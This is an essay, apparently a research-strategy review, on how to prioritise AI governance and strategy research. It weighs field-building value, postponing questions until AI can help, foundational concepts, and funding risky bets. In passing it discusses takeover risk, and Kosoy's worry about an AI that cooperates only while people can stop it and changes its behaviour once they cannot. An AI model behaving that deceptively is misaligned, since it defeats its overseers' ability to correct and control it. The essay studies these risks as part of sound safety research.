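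Dafoe starts from the important decisions that politicians, generals, diplomats, company heads and AI researchers will eventually make. He considers research useful if it helps them decide well. In what he calls the product model, research does this by providing a written answer to a specific question. The model suits vaccine research, where everyone knows what the product should be and what it is for.

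In the field-building model, most of the value of research comes from the effects of doing it. The work brings experts from other fields into AI and makes researchers more competent. It also gives people with thoughtful views the authority to be heard, and gives junior researchers training, contacts and jobs. Dafoe guesses that "perhaps ~80%" of the value of AI governance research comes from effects like these.

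Suppose a young researcher spends a year studying how inspectors could verify a treaty that limits AI chips. Governments then choose a different kind of agreement, so nobody needs her answer. She has still learned how companies make and sell chips, met officials and engineers, and shown that she can finish a difficult project. She can now help governments work out how to monitor the agreement they did choose. If the project had an expected value of 10 units and Dafoe's figure applied to it, only 2 units would have come from the written answer.

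The remaining 8 units could also shrink, because what she learned about chips could lose much of its value if chips turn out not to matter for controlling AI. If half of the 8 units depended on chips, 4 would be left. Dafoe's figure is also a guess about AI governance research in general, and he gives no measurements for it. He was leading an AI governance research centre at the time, so he had seen these effects himself, but he also had a reason to think well of them.

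His historical example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and sketched their political consequences, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on details Wells couldn't have known, including US-Soviet relations, espionage, and the personalities involved. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people such as Robert Oppenheimer, and Dafoe thinks Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it poorly.

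Dafoe expects any detailed plan for the international control of AI to fail if people write it many years in advance, but he still thinks trying to write one is good preparation. So the field-building model also supports strategy research, because a person who tries to plan the whole transition learns a lot and meets useful people.

Narrow projects have some practical advantages as training. A newcomer can often finish one within a year, which is rarely true of a worldview investigation. Other people can check a narrow answer more easily, which helps them judge who is good at the work. And an expert on arms control can study verification without first accepting someone else's view of how AI will develop. These benefits still depend on people trying to answer the question well. Dafoe compares this to government grants for basic science, which officials award mainly on the merits of the research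 even though they justify the spending partly by the expertise it creates.

Dafoe's view of where the risk lies also affects the case for many small projects. If the main danger is that one company soon builds a superintelligent agent, it makes sense to concentrate on the few companies that might do so. But he also takes seriously a world with many interacting AI systems, and one in which AI changes society as electricity did. In those cases, the risk and the chances to reduce it are spread over many more situations. He therefore wants a broad range of research, but warns against funding every problem in social science and computer science. This breadth makes it harder to choose what to fund, because fewer areas can be dismissed at the start.

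### Finding and filling a gap

Published reviews of the field are one place to look for gaps. For technical work, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety* has come out yearly since 2023. For each research agenda it covers, it gives a short summary, the theory of change, some of the people involved, known criticisms and recent papers. For governance, Matthijs Maas's 2023 literature review *Advanced AI Governance* sorts research into work that clarifies the problems, work that identifies what people could do about them, and work that recommends particular policies.

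A reader can use such maps to find gaps by comparing one list with another. She might check whether anybody has proposed a policy for each problem in the governance review, or look for a safety problem that no technical agenda addresses. She then has to find out why the gap exists. Researchers may have neglected the problem, tried it and given up, or worked on it under another name. She can start by reading the published criticisms and talking to the people named in a review, since a short conversation can save her from repeating a failed project.

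Daniel's example of data on AI inputs shows how someone can find a gap without first mapping the whole field. He looked at existing collections, including AI Impacts' page on research funding and the AI Index, and judged both substantially incomplete. The AI Index had more resources, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation. Companies keep much of the information private, and academics probably get little credit for compiling other people's figures. The work also needs someone with the initiative to maintain a dataset for years.

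Suppose a forecaster believes that AI will transform the economy once developers train systems with 1,000 times as much computing power as they use now. That will take about ten years if the amount doubles every year, or about five if it quadruples. A funder choosing between a safety agenda that needs seven years and one that needs three would want to know which rate is right, because the longer agenda finishes in time only at the slower rate. The person collecting this data doesn't need to know about either agenda.

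More precision isn't always useful, though. If the funder already knows that computing power grows by a factor of four to five each year, she can estimate the wait at about 4.3 to 5 years. The seven-year agenda is too slow either way, so narrowing the range further wouldn't affect her choice. The gap that Daniel found has also shrunk since 2019. Epoch AI, a research group founded in 2022, now publishes data on the computing power that developers use to train AI systems.

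### Drift and dead ends

Researchers who choose one answerable question after another may drift towards whatever is easy to measure. Polanyi included accuracy in his definition of scientific value, and thought it helped physics make up for having a less interesting subject than biology. Dafoe adds that researchers must promise something concrete to win grants, and that their careers depend heavily on what they publish. In AI safety, counting how often a model gives dangerous answers in a test is much easier than finding out whether the result would lead a company to delay a profitable release.

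Choosing the easier question is often sensible. Suppose a researcher has a 10% chance of answering a question worth 10 units in a year, and a 90% chance of answering one worth 2 units. The easier question has the higher expected value, 1.8 units against 1. If the harder question were worth 30 units, its expected value would be 3 and she should choose it. But if her next job depends on finishing a paper, she will probably choose the easier question in both cases. Funders can reduce this problem by paying for serious attempts at hard questions and publishing the failures.

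Anyone using Lindblom's method deliberately ignores important outcomes and values, which is less dangerous when many groups work independently and one studies what another has ignored. But if all the groups find the same things easy to measure, they will probably leave out the same things.

Small improvements can also keep a field on an approach that can't get much better. Suppose the current approach scores 10 out of 20 and can't go higher. A different approach could eventually score 15, but would score only 4 at first. A field that accepts only improvements would reject the early versions of the new approach and stay at 10. Etzioni had this kind of problem in mind when he complained that incrementalism misses major innovations.

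Bendor would reply that people are bad at evaluating options very different from what they know. The new approach might never reach 15, and a field that abandoned the old one for it could end up at 4. One success is enough here, so it again makes sense for teams to start from different places. A list of published gaps can make that less likely if most of the gaps belong to the most popular approach.

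A funder could instead give a few teams several years to develop a different approach, without comparing their early results to those of the established one. She would first have to decide which ideas deserve that much time, and she can't learn that from a list of known gaps.

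## The case for answering only the questions that cannot wait

### The just-in-time argument

A list of known gaps also doesn't show when anyone will need the answers. In *Which questions can't we punt?*, Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar advise AI strategy researchers to focus on the early part of the AI transition, even if this means postponing questions that matter more in the end.

Researchers can't get to every open question now. The argument for leaving some until later is based on the expectation that AI systems will eventually do much of this research and that more people will take an interest in it. If humanity then does 100 times as much strategic research as it does now, a year of present work will add very little to the total. But present work keeps its value if it informs a decision that must be made before the extra help arrives, or if it makes that help arrive sooner or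 work better.

Suppose a researcher can study either how governments should inspect AI companies over the next two years, or what constitution would suit a society that includes superintelligent AI systems. The constitution might matter far more. But if AI systems can do excellent legal and political research in five years, they can help write it then, whereas they would be too late to help with the inspections.

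The paper puts the end of the early period a month or two after humanity's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times its present level, to give the new capacity time to produce something. Its guess is that this point is about 5 years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. Such a wide range makes the rule hard to apply, because a question about a decision due in seven years can wait if the added capacity arrives in five years but not if it takes 15.

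The marker also depends on how good AI becomes at strategy. If AI systems learn strategic research later than other skills, a great deal could happen before the early period ends. The paper acknowledges this, and it also assumes that AI progress will be fairly continuous, so that small transformations usually come before the corresponding big ones. If superintelligence arrived very suddenly, there might be no stage in which weaker AI systems helped people prepare for it.

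### What to keep and what to postpone

The authors sort the questions they would work on now into five clusters.

| Cluster | An example of its questions |
|---|---|
| Understanding the early period | Will a few companies come to dominate AI? |
| Preparing for early challenges | Which of society's checks and balances will stop working once AI plays a large role? |
| Looking ahead | Which early choices will be hard to reverse? |
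| Exploring the available levers | What should people automate early, and how can they do it well? |
| Clarifying foundational questions | Which AI systems should people regard as entities, and which as tools? |

Foundational questions are on the list partly because AI might learn to do research with existing concepts before it can devise good new ones.

Under this proposal, researchers would postpone each question on topics that mostly concern later stages, such as space governance, unless there is a positive reason to think it is urgent. The test applies to individual questions, so it doesn't rule out whole topics. In law, researchers would postpone designing a legal system for coexisting with superintelligent AI agents but keep working on laws for weaker systems. On AI welfare, they would postpone the details of how companies should respond when AI systems report on their own states. They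 would still ask when AI systems that deserve moral consideration might appear, and which early decisions about them might be hard to change.

Even when a question can wait, they often recommend a cheap first attempt at an answer, partly in case they have misjudged the timing.

Vaintrob and colleagues doubt that people can reliably decide what a good distant future looks like and then reason backwards to the present, though they accept that this could help in principle. A supporter of comprehensive strategy might object that nobody can choose good early actions without knowing where they are supposed to lead. But the distant future will be very different from the present, and the reasoning has to pass through several periods, each with a vast number of options. If a researcher had a 70% chance of getting each of four steps right, and the steps were independent, her chance of getting all four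 right would be only 24%.

They prefer to look ahead to a medium-term "foresight horizon". For example, they would ask what might happen between the end of the early period and the time when the world economy has grown a hundredfold, and which starting conditions would make that interval go well. This is still large-scale strategy research, and the just-in-time approach requires it too, because a researcher has to know something about the later period to tell which early mistakes would be permanent.

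### Timing as a weight

One reader's reply under the memo turned the argument into a calculation. Let *p* be the chance that people and AI systems will do more than 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer. If they do, work done today keeps about 1% of its value. If they don't, it keeps all of it. The expected value of today's work is therefore its original value multiplied by

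(1 − *p*) + 0.01*p*.

When *p* is 50%, the multiplier is 0.505, so the work loses about half its value. When *p* is 90%, the multiplier is 0.109, and the work loses about nine-tenths.

Whether this should change a researcher's mind depends on her other options. Suppose a late question would be worth 10 units if no AI help arrived, and her best early question is worth 3. If *p* is 50%, the late question is still worth about 5 units, so she should choose it. If *p* is 90%, it is worth only about 1.1, and she should switch to the early question. The reader pointed out that the value of a person's work varies a lot between topics, so a difference of more than two to one isn't rare.

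The same reply covered how a whole field should divide its effort, assuming logarithmic returns, where each doubling of the work on a topic adds the same amount of value. If *w* is a topic's weight after the discount for timing and *x* is the total work on it, the value is *w* ln *x*, and extra work adds value at the rate *w*/*x*. The best division makes this rate equal across topics, because otherwise moving a researcher from one topic to another would do more good. So the work on each topic should be proportional to its weight.

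If three equally important topics have a 0, 50% and 90% chance of receiving overwhelming later work, their weights are about 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Out of 160 researchers, 100 should work on the first topic, 50 on the second and 10 on the third, or about 62%, 31% and 6%. Together, the second and third topics would get a good deal more work than a quick first attempt at each.

The result is sensitive to how quickly returns diminish, though. The table keeps the same weights and changes only this assumption.

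| Returns to more work on a topic | *p* = 0 | *p* = 50% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminish slowly: four times the work gives twice the value | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| Logarithmic: each doubling adds the same value | 62% | 31% | 6% |
| Diminish quickly: doubling the work cuts the value of the next unit to a quarter | 49% | 35% | 16% |

If returns diminish slowly, the late topic gets almost nothing and the rule works much like a filter. If they diminish quickly, it gets about a sixth of the researchers. Nobody has measured how quickly returns to strategy research diminish. But when only a handful of people have ever worked on a topic, the first few good papers probably add much more than later ones, so it would be unwise to leave any important topic with no researchers.

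### Worlds where AI help never comes

Cotton-Barratt agreed with the mathematics but had two doubts about how the reader had used it. One was that treating timing as a simple discount could hide the purpose of the work. If a late question matters today mainly because AI help might not arrive in time, researchers should plan for the worlds where it doesn't. Someone writing about how to govern superintelligent systems would then have to assume that the officials reading her paper won't have much better AI advice. That might lead her to write a short set of safe defaults, since nobody would be available to complete an ambitious theory.

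Research might also do more or less good in worlds where AI help doesn't arrive than in others. Cotton-Barratt expected those worlds to go worse on the whole, but he was unsure whether people today have more influence over them. At a *p* of 90%, the multiplier rises from 0.11 to 0.31 if research does three times as much good there, and falls to about 0.04 if it does a third as much.

People may also be able to make timely AI help more likely, which Cotton-Barratt considered an important kind of influence. Suppose good AI help with strategy would be worth 1,000 units across all the postponed questions. A project that raised the chance of getting it by one percentage point would be worth 10 units, as much as the researcher's late question before any discount. This is a strong reason to work on the AI tools, if people can tell which projects raise the chance.

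The reader's other doubt was about how high *p* can reasonably go. He thought it was hard to be more than 90% confident that a great deal of AI analysis would arrive before a key issue came to a head. The people who need the analysis might not have access to the best tools, or might need it early so that others have time to get used to the ideas. AI might also become very good at engineering well before it is good at conceptual work.

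Cotton-Barratt thought higher confidence was sometimes reasonable, because some future tasks will be much harder than others. He suggested that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that the world would have far more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. The comparison works well for dividing up galaxies, which requires enormous technological progress first, but less well for a legal question that might become urgent as soon as companies deploy a new kind of AI agent.

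Because of this disagreement about probabilities, two people could accept every step of the argument and still disagree about whether a topic deserves a research team or an occasional paper. Moving from 90% to 99% lowers the multiplier from 0.109 to about 0.02. On the logarithmic model, a topic at 90% should get about a tenth as many researchers as one that can't wait, and a topic at 99% about a fiftieth.

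### Lead times and learning by doing

Another reader thought the argument suited strategy research because such research is almost entirely thinking, which AI could speed up a great deal. Other preparation, such as the reader's example of monitoring and defence against biological threats, also needs equipment, institutions or trust, which can take a long time to build.

If people will need something in *N* years and it takes *L* years to put in place, they have to decide on it within *N* − *L* years. Suppose a warning system for new diseases takes four years to build and people will need it in six. They have to choose a design within two years, so an excellent AI-written design in year five would come too late. A question about a distant danger can therefore be urgent. Building a coalition can also take years, and Vaintrob and colleagues allow for this by asking which ideas people need to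 start paying attention to now. Researchers who use their rule should judge urgency by the date of the decision, which may be much earlier than the date of the danger.

Some late questions may also be worth starting because people learn how to automate the work by doing it. A reader compared this to hiring, which is easier for a manager who knows how to do the job well. Someone who has written several analyses of AI treaties is more likely to notice when an AI system's analysis leaves out enforcement, and her analyses could also serve as training data. This is a reason to answer a few late questions carefully as examples, but not to try to answer them all. The same reader wondered whether strategy researchers should instead concentrate on making the handover to AI go well.

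Strategic work may also have benefits beyond the document it produces. Forethought, a research group that studies how to handle very fast AI progress, published *AI tools for strategic awareness*, which describes tools that could produce scenario plans on demand. A commenter with experience of scenario planning replied that the main value often comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future, and that it is unclear how often anyone reads the results.

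This is close to Dafoe's view that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from its effects on people and the field. If he is right, timing matters much less. Suppose an early and a late project are each worth 10 units, of which 2 come from the written answer. If *p* is 90%, the late project's answer is worth only about 0.2, but the whole project is still worth about 8.2. The early project is then better by only about a fifth. If all the value lay in the answer, it would be about nine times better. This assumes that the late project trains people in skills they can use before AI help arrives. If AI later replaces the experts as well as their papers, some of the other 8 units will be lost too.

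AI welfare raises another problem because early habits can stick. One reader agreed with the authors that their detailed questions could wait, but thought research on cheap ways to protect AI systems was worth doing now, to keep companies and the public from settling on bad norms. The authors ask which decisions are hard to reverse, and that question could lead them to the same conclusion.

There may also be questions that people should answer for themselves, however capable AI becomes. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?*, a post that grew out of a retreat session run by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, calls for a principled view of which questions these are and which questions AI systems can answer well and safely. A plausible example is what kind of society people want to live in. AI might help them understand the options, but that wouldn't make it right to hand over the choice.

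### AI systems as researchers in 2026

The case for postponing questions depends on AI becoming good at strategic research in time. There is little direct evidence on this, but two experiments from 2026 tested AI systems on other kinds of research, with very different results.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (AI models that can use a computer and carry out many steps by themselves) the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents couldn't find the answers online. The researchers who wrote those papers, after spending months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers.

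The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and additional credit for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables no longer matches the kind it was built for.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the weak reasoning and the dense writing. They were more impressed by the literature reviews, and said the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first ideas. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, although the researchers had to fix one bug in the software that ran them.

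The agents failed mainly at deciding what to do next. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper claiming that no such detector could work, even though it had 110 hours left. Both had access to an AI reviewer, which never recommended accepting a draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

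Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software. The agent found a better dataset, but it again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. This makes it less likely that the failures came from one model or one piece of software.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself to superintelligence. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model and plans to repeat the work with newer models. Before the experiment, nearly all the colleagues the team surveyed expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, which didn't happen. Today's judgements about what AI can't do may turn out just as wrong in a year or two.

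The other experiment was much more favourable to AI. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also used Claude Opus 4.8 and covered ten known faults in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each fault, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier work, proposed and tested ways to train a small model, and shared the results.

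Each test measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance a method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five tests, so a method that closed none of the gap on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the automated researchers had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

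Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the automated researchers beat the best human idea for each one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas before submitting them, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 scored attempts.

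They also found that starting the automated researchers on a human idea didn't improve the results. But people had already chosen the ten faults and the tests that defined success, and those choices involved most of the strategic judgement. The finding therefore doesn't show that AI no longer needs people to set its direction.

Because both experiments used the same model, the difference in results probably has a lot to do with the task. The automated researchers could try a method, get a score within hours and try again. The agents in the other experiment had to decide what would count as a good answer. Strategy research is much more like the second task, because nobody can test many versions of a treaty and keep the one that scores highest.

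AI companies have also published measures of how much research their systems do, but these are self-reported. Anthropic has cited Claude's rising success rate, as judged by a language model, on coding sessions it calls open-ended, according to Kirgis and colleagues. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but didn't mention this in the 81-page document it published about the model's capabilities and safety. Both claims concern coding and training models, so even if accurate, they don't show that an AI system can choose a good national policy or tell which research programme deserves funding.

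### From research skill to strategic skill

Forecasting is closer to strategy. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, built a set of 1,417 questions about events with known outcomes and a fixed collection of 15 million documents for AI agents to search. They wanted to learn why some forecasters are more accurate than others, which an ordinary ranking doesn't show. Better forecasts would help with strategy, but a planner must also work out which forecasts matter and what to do about them. Vaintrob and colleagues make a similar point about people, who can forecast single quantities reasonably well without knowing where to intervene.

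Professional strategists seem to use AI mainly for routine tasks. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* drew on the views of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries, who valued AI mostly for saving time on repetitive work. Many doubted the quality of what it wrote and its ability to look beyond existing knowledge. The experts were judging tools they had used, so their opinions are weak evidence about newer systems.

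Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argued in March that the main bottleneck in alignment research was turning vague concerns into precise questions and judging which directions matter. He thought AI was unlikely to replace human judgement in this within 18 months. Kirgis and colleagues' results fit his view, but they aren't independent support for it, because Africa helped grade the agents' papers.

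There is also a general reason to expect AI to become good at strategy late. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), James Tillman of Forethought suggests that AI systems can probably make better use of extra computing power where small steps forward are easy to recognise, as in mathematics or hacking. In strategy, even experts often can't tell whether a new draft is closer to the truth. Tillman expects the gains to spread to new subjects as AI gets better at noticing subtle progress, so the delay may not last.

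If AI does a lot of strategic research before people can check it properly, the amount of research may overstate how much has been learned. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The same could happen in strategy, where answers are even harder to check.

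The case for waiting would hold even if AI research were somewhat unreliable. On the logarithmic model, if AI produced 100 times as much research as people do now but only a tenth of it was good, and people could tell which tenth, work done today would still keep only about 9% of its value. A much worse problem would arise if the systems all made the same mistake, because more research would then make people more confident but no more accurate. To tell whether the early period has ended, people would have to measure how much good research they can get, which is harder than counting papers.

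This evidence makes it more likely that there will be a stretch when AI does much of the engineering at AI companies but can't yet give reliable advice on strategy. It doesn't show that AI systems were skilled at open-ended strategy in 2026, or rule out that they will be by 2031, the authors' central guess for the end of the early period. During such a stretch, companies and governments might have to decide without reliable AI advice how fast to proceed, whom to give access to the systems and when to stop. Researchers who accept the just-in-time argument should therefore treat questions about that stretch as urgent, including some they would have postponed if they expected AI to get better at everything at the same pace.

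## The case for foundational work before its use is known

People can only judge whether a question is urgent if they have the concepts to ask it properly. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks AI strategy often lacks those concepts. Around the start of 2026, in a thread on the online forum LessWrong, he argued that people should stop trying to produce "strategy research" and instead do the kind of work that gave other fields their basic concepts.

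### Ngo's argument

Ngo begins by saying that people in AI safety don't take crucial considerations seriously enough. Many of them accept, for example, that their movement may have sped up AI development, and that work on AI governance turned the current US administration against AI safety. But Ngo says almost nobody is trying to work out how to avoid more such mistakes.

He then names physics, statistics and computer science as fields whose conclusions hold up. Researchers have tested the basic concepts of these fields against reality in so many ways that it is hard to imagine they are completely wrong. Relativity changed what physicists meant by space and time, but Newton's mechanics still works for most practical purposes. For a spacecraft leaving Earth at 11 kilometres per second, relativity changes the calculated momentum by less than one part in a billion.

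By comparison, Ngo finds many of the concepts in AI strategy "thin". Some are too vague. Even "extinction" has unclear cases, such as a future in which everyone has uploaded their mind to a computer. "Lock-in", the idea that the values ruling the future could become fixed, is much vaguer. Ngo gives most of his probability to outcomes that don't clearly count as either lock-in or its absence. If he is right, two forecasters who put the chance of lock-in at 30% and 60% can't settle their disagreement by forecasting more carefully.

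Other concepts are precise but don't explain much. Researchers can easily score people's personalities on many scales, but most of the scales are too arbitrary to connect with anything else known about how people think. Ngo makes the same complaint about Google DeepMind's "levels of AGI".

Ngo uses the simulation argument, which concludes that we may be living in a computer simulation, as an example of an idea that introduced few new concepts. The conclusion would be enormously important if true, yet it has had very little impact. Ngo thinks this is partly because people still describe everything inside the simulation with their old concepts and have almost none for what is outside it. The case for AI takeover risk had far more impact, and it introduced many linked concepts. These include instrumental convergence (the tendency of very different goals to give an AI the same reasons to seek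 resources and power) and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down).

Ngo therefore recommends work like the theories of probability, information and computation, the experiments that open up a new science, or the philosophy behind modern political ideas. Such work extends beyond mathematics, and much of it would involve data.

One problem with Ngo's argument is that he chose fields that succeeded. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning with phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped from things as they burned, and their linked concepts turned out to be wrong. Another problem is that physicists could repeat their experiments, whereas the AI transition will happen only once. Researchers can still run many tests on parts of the transition, such as how groups of AI systems bargain, so Ngo's approach looks more promising for those parts than for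 lock-in.

People who share Ngo's concern about concepts disagree about which ones are bad. In another LessWrong discussion, one writer wanted to drop "takeoff speed" but keep "AI alignment", which Ngo considers too vague for strategy research. A reader replied that the question behind "takeoff speed", whether AI progress will be smooth or sudden, had been central to disagreements about AI safety for about ten years.

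### Strategic ideas that needed no new ontology

Ngo's main critic in the thread was apparently Tom Davidson of Forethought, whose research covers two of the subjects the critic raised, AI-enabled coups and very fast AI progress. The critic listed strategic ideas that had been useful without introducing a big new ontology:

- the original case for AI takeover risk
- the simulation argument
- the vulnerable world hypothesis, that people will eventually invent something that lets whoever has it easily destroy everyone else
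- the standard arguments for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a major priority
- the argument that preventing extinction or other existential catastrophes is a practical way to affect that future
- astronomical waste, the idea that space contains vast resources, of which people would lose very little by waiting a century to collect them
- the risk that people will use AI to seize power
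- the importance of using AI to improve how society reasons and coordinates
- the risk of an intelligence explosion that needs only better software

The critic accepted that some big contributions, such as *Reframing Superintelligence*, consist of a new ontology, but thought these were less common.

The two disagreed most about the first item. The critic explains takeover risk to friends without any special terms, saying that AI will be much smarter than people and will want different things, so it will want to take power. Technical terms such as corrigibility become useful when somebody tries to reduce the risk. On this view, spotting a problem takes fewer new concepts than solving it. The critic likewise argued that recognising how much society's reasoning matters is valuable before anyone has a good theory of how to improve it.

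*Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* goes further, arguing that making obscure problems understandable to others is more important than working on solutions, because a solution is unlikely to reach deployed AI systems while the people in charge don't understand the problem.

Ngo thinks that developing the concepts for a robust case that AI will probably cause a catastrophe would get researchers most of the way to solving alignment, so he doesn't sharply separate making that case from doing technical work. He also suspects that people spend too much effort raising awareness because it gains them influence quickly, while trying to understand a problem deeply is harder and riskier. He admits that being a contrarian also brings quick attention.

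The critic pointed out that several of the ideas on the list each fit into one sentence of ordinary language. Ngo replied that the same is true of evolutionary fitness and Galileo's laws of motion. He judges a set of concepts by whether they work together to produce good explanations and predictions. This is a better test than novelty, but it is hard to apply early, when only one or two of the concepts exist.

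Ngo also expects that if somebody uses AI to seize power, it will often be unclear how far the AI is responsible. The critic thought clear cases were also plausible, in which people seize power with an obedient AI, or a misaligned AI acts against developers who never wanted power. The distinction matters because some safeguards against misaligned AI do nothing to stop people from seizing power with an obedient one. Ngo conceded that he hadn't fully argued for his view.

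### Certainty, side effects and chaos

The critic agreed that being more than 90% confident of an AI catastrophe would plausibly require much deeper understanding, but thought people should act at far lower probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and a policy that does 1 unit of harm would remove a tenth of the risk. The policy is worth adopting whenever the risk is above 10%, so the decision doesn't depend on whether the risk is 20% or 90%.

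This works only if people know whether the policy raises or lowers the risk. If there is a 40% chance that it backfires and raises the risk by a tenth instead, the risk has to be above 50% for the policy to be worthwhile. If the chance of backfiring is 50%, no level of risk is high enough. Ngo's examples of past mistakes are of this kind, so the critic's point about low thresholds doesn't rebut them.

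By the end of the thread, Ngo and the critic agreed on much. The critic accepted that the history of crucial considerations is a good reason to seek deep understanding, that "lock-in" could use a better ontology, and that a problem as complex as alignment might need new concepts before anyone can fully solve it. Ngo regarded the ontologies of longtermism and existential risk as thin but not useless.

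The remaining disagreement depended on how much of society's unpredictability a better theory could remove. The critic suspected that the effects of AI safety work are uncertain mainly because social and political processes are chaotic, and that removing this uncertainty might take something like running many simulations of societies like ours. Ngo replied that the planets' movements also looked arbitrary before Kepler found his laws, and that the easiest way to simulate something is to have a good theory of it. The critic answered that some things really are chaotic, but agreed that it is unclear how much of the uncertainty comes from chaos.

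Both could be partly right, as weather forecasting shows. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather 1,000 times more accurately then adds only about 20 days of useful forecasts, however good the theory is. But meteorologists can say with confidence that January will be colder than July in London. Likewise, a theory of politics might show which kinds of campaign often backfire, even if it can't predict whether a particular campaign would. That would be enough to prevent some of the mistakes that worry Ngo.

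### Kosoy's four metastrategies

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, gives foundational research a more specific role. She distinguishes an alignment strategy, such as teaching an AI to learn human values, from a "metastrategy", a general way of arriving at a working solution in time, and compares four metastrategies.

| Metastrategy | What people would do | Kosoy's main worries |
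|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Stop as much other work on AI capabilities as possible, develop a theory of agents that supports reliable alignment methods, then test it in cautious steps | Somebody else builds unaligned AI first |
| Incrementalist | Find an advance in AI by any means, align the new system, check the result and repeat | Secrets leak, the checks are unreliable and progress comes in jumps |
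| Butlerian | Postpone transformative AI indefinitely | Preventing it without advanced AI's help is extremely hard, and success would give up enormous value |
| Transhumanist | Stop as much AI work as possible, make people much more intelligent and leave the problem to them | This may be harder than alignment, and could damage people's values unnoticed |

Kosoy prefers the conservative approach to the incrementalist one, which she regards as more or less what safety-conscious people at leading AI companies present as their plan. Her first objection to incrementalism is that a new capability can leak before anybody knows how to align it, and less responsible developers can then build on it. Theoretical discoveries can leak too, but turning them into a dangerous system usually takes more work.

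Her second objection is that developers would struggle to detect an AI that cooperates because it knows people can stop it, and that would change its behaviour once they can't. Developers would need tools that reveal its motives, which they were far from having when Kosoy wrote. Even with such a tool, they would need a sound theory or another reliable measurement to know that it worked.

She also expects AI progress to come in jumps, and a new design could make earlier alignment methods useless. Aligning a system would then take longer, leaving more time for a leak. If the chance of a leak is 3% each month, a company that needs 3 months to align a new system has about a 9% chance of a leak in that time. If a surprising design means it needs 24 months, the chance rises to about 52%.

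These are strong objections to relying on the incrementalist approach alone, but they are less convincing as a case for the conservative one. That approach also depends on stopping other developers, and Kosoy says its theory still has a long way to go. Some critics doubt that such a theory is even possible. Kosoy replies that a competent civilisation would at least make a serious attempt before trying anything else, though she accepts that this doesn't prove it is the best course for ours.

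Kosoy's research also has a theory of impact, in which the mathematics would support alignment methods that developers would then test and use. Nobody knows whether the mathematics exists. Ngo's recommendation is more open-ended, since he can't say beforehand which concepts will matter. But he shares Kosoy's hope, and in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* he praises Resolution, an organisation that has recruited for this type of research, for taking seriously the idea of "deep, principled theories of intelligence".

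### Paying for rare successes

Research that will probably fail can still be worth funding if success would be valuable enough. Holden Karnofsky made this case in *Hits-based Giving* (2016), where he wrote that Open Philanthropy would consider supporting work with a more than 90% chance of failure. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, who paid for much of the research that led to the contraceptive pill.

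Suppose a funder makes 20 grants of 1 unit each, and each has a 5% chance of producing something worth 100 units. On average, she would get back five times what she spends. But there is a 36% chance that all 20 will fail, so even a sensible funder could easily get nothing back.

A bad funder's results would look much the same. If each of her grants had a 0.5% chance of success, she would expect to lose half her money, and all 20 grants would fail about 90% of the time. Twenty failures are therefore only 2.5 times as likely under the bad funder as under the good one. Even a long run of failures is weak evidence against the claim that a project may prove useful.

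It is also difficult for the funder to judge the work by something other than its results. TsviBT argues in *All of TsviBT's Comments + Replies* that many of the biggest gains probably lie in neglected areas, but that the funding process is easier to game there because funders understand these areas less well and applicants have less of a record. Ngo agrees that funders struggle to tell in advance who will do good research.

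Ngo's approach is to fund people whose thinking he knows well. In *ricraz's Shortform*, posted under his user name, he listed about $460,000 of donations from a single year, including $100,000 from a fund that let him choose the recipients. He first funded things he thought the whole AI safety community should support, but came to prefer bets based on his own research taste because they seemed the best way to get "outsized returns". One recipient was a researcher whose vision he admired, although he was unsure how likely the researcher's plans were to achieve it.

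This makes sense for someone who has years of relevant experience and controls a small share of the field's money. It would be a riskier rule for large funders, because they might all trust the same few people. *Good research takes are not sufficient for good strategic* also warns that a good research record is only weak evidence of good judgement about the big picture. Such a record is better evidence that someone can make progress on a hard concept than that the concept matters.

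### When to start without a theory of impact

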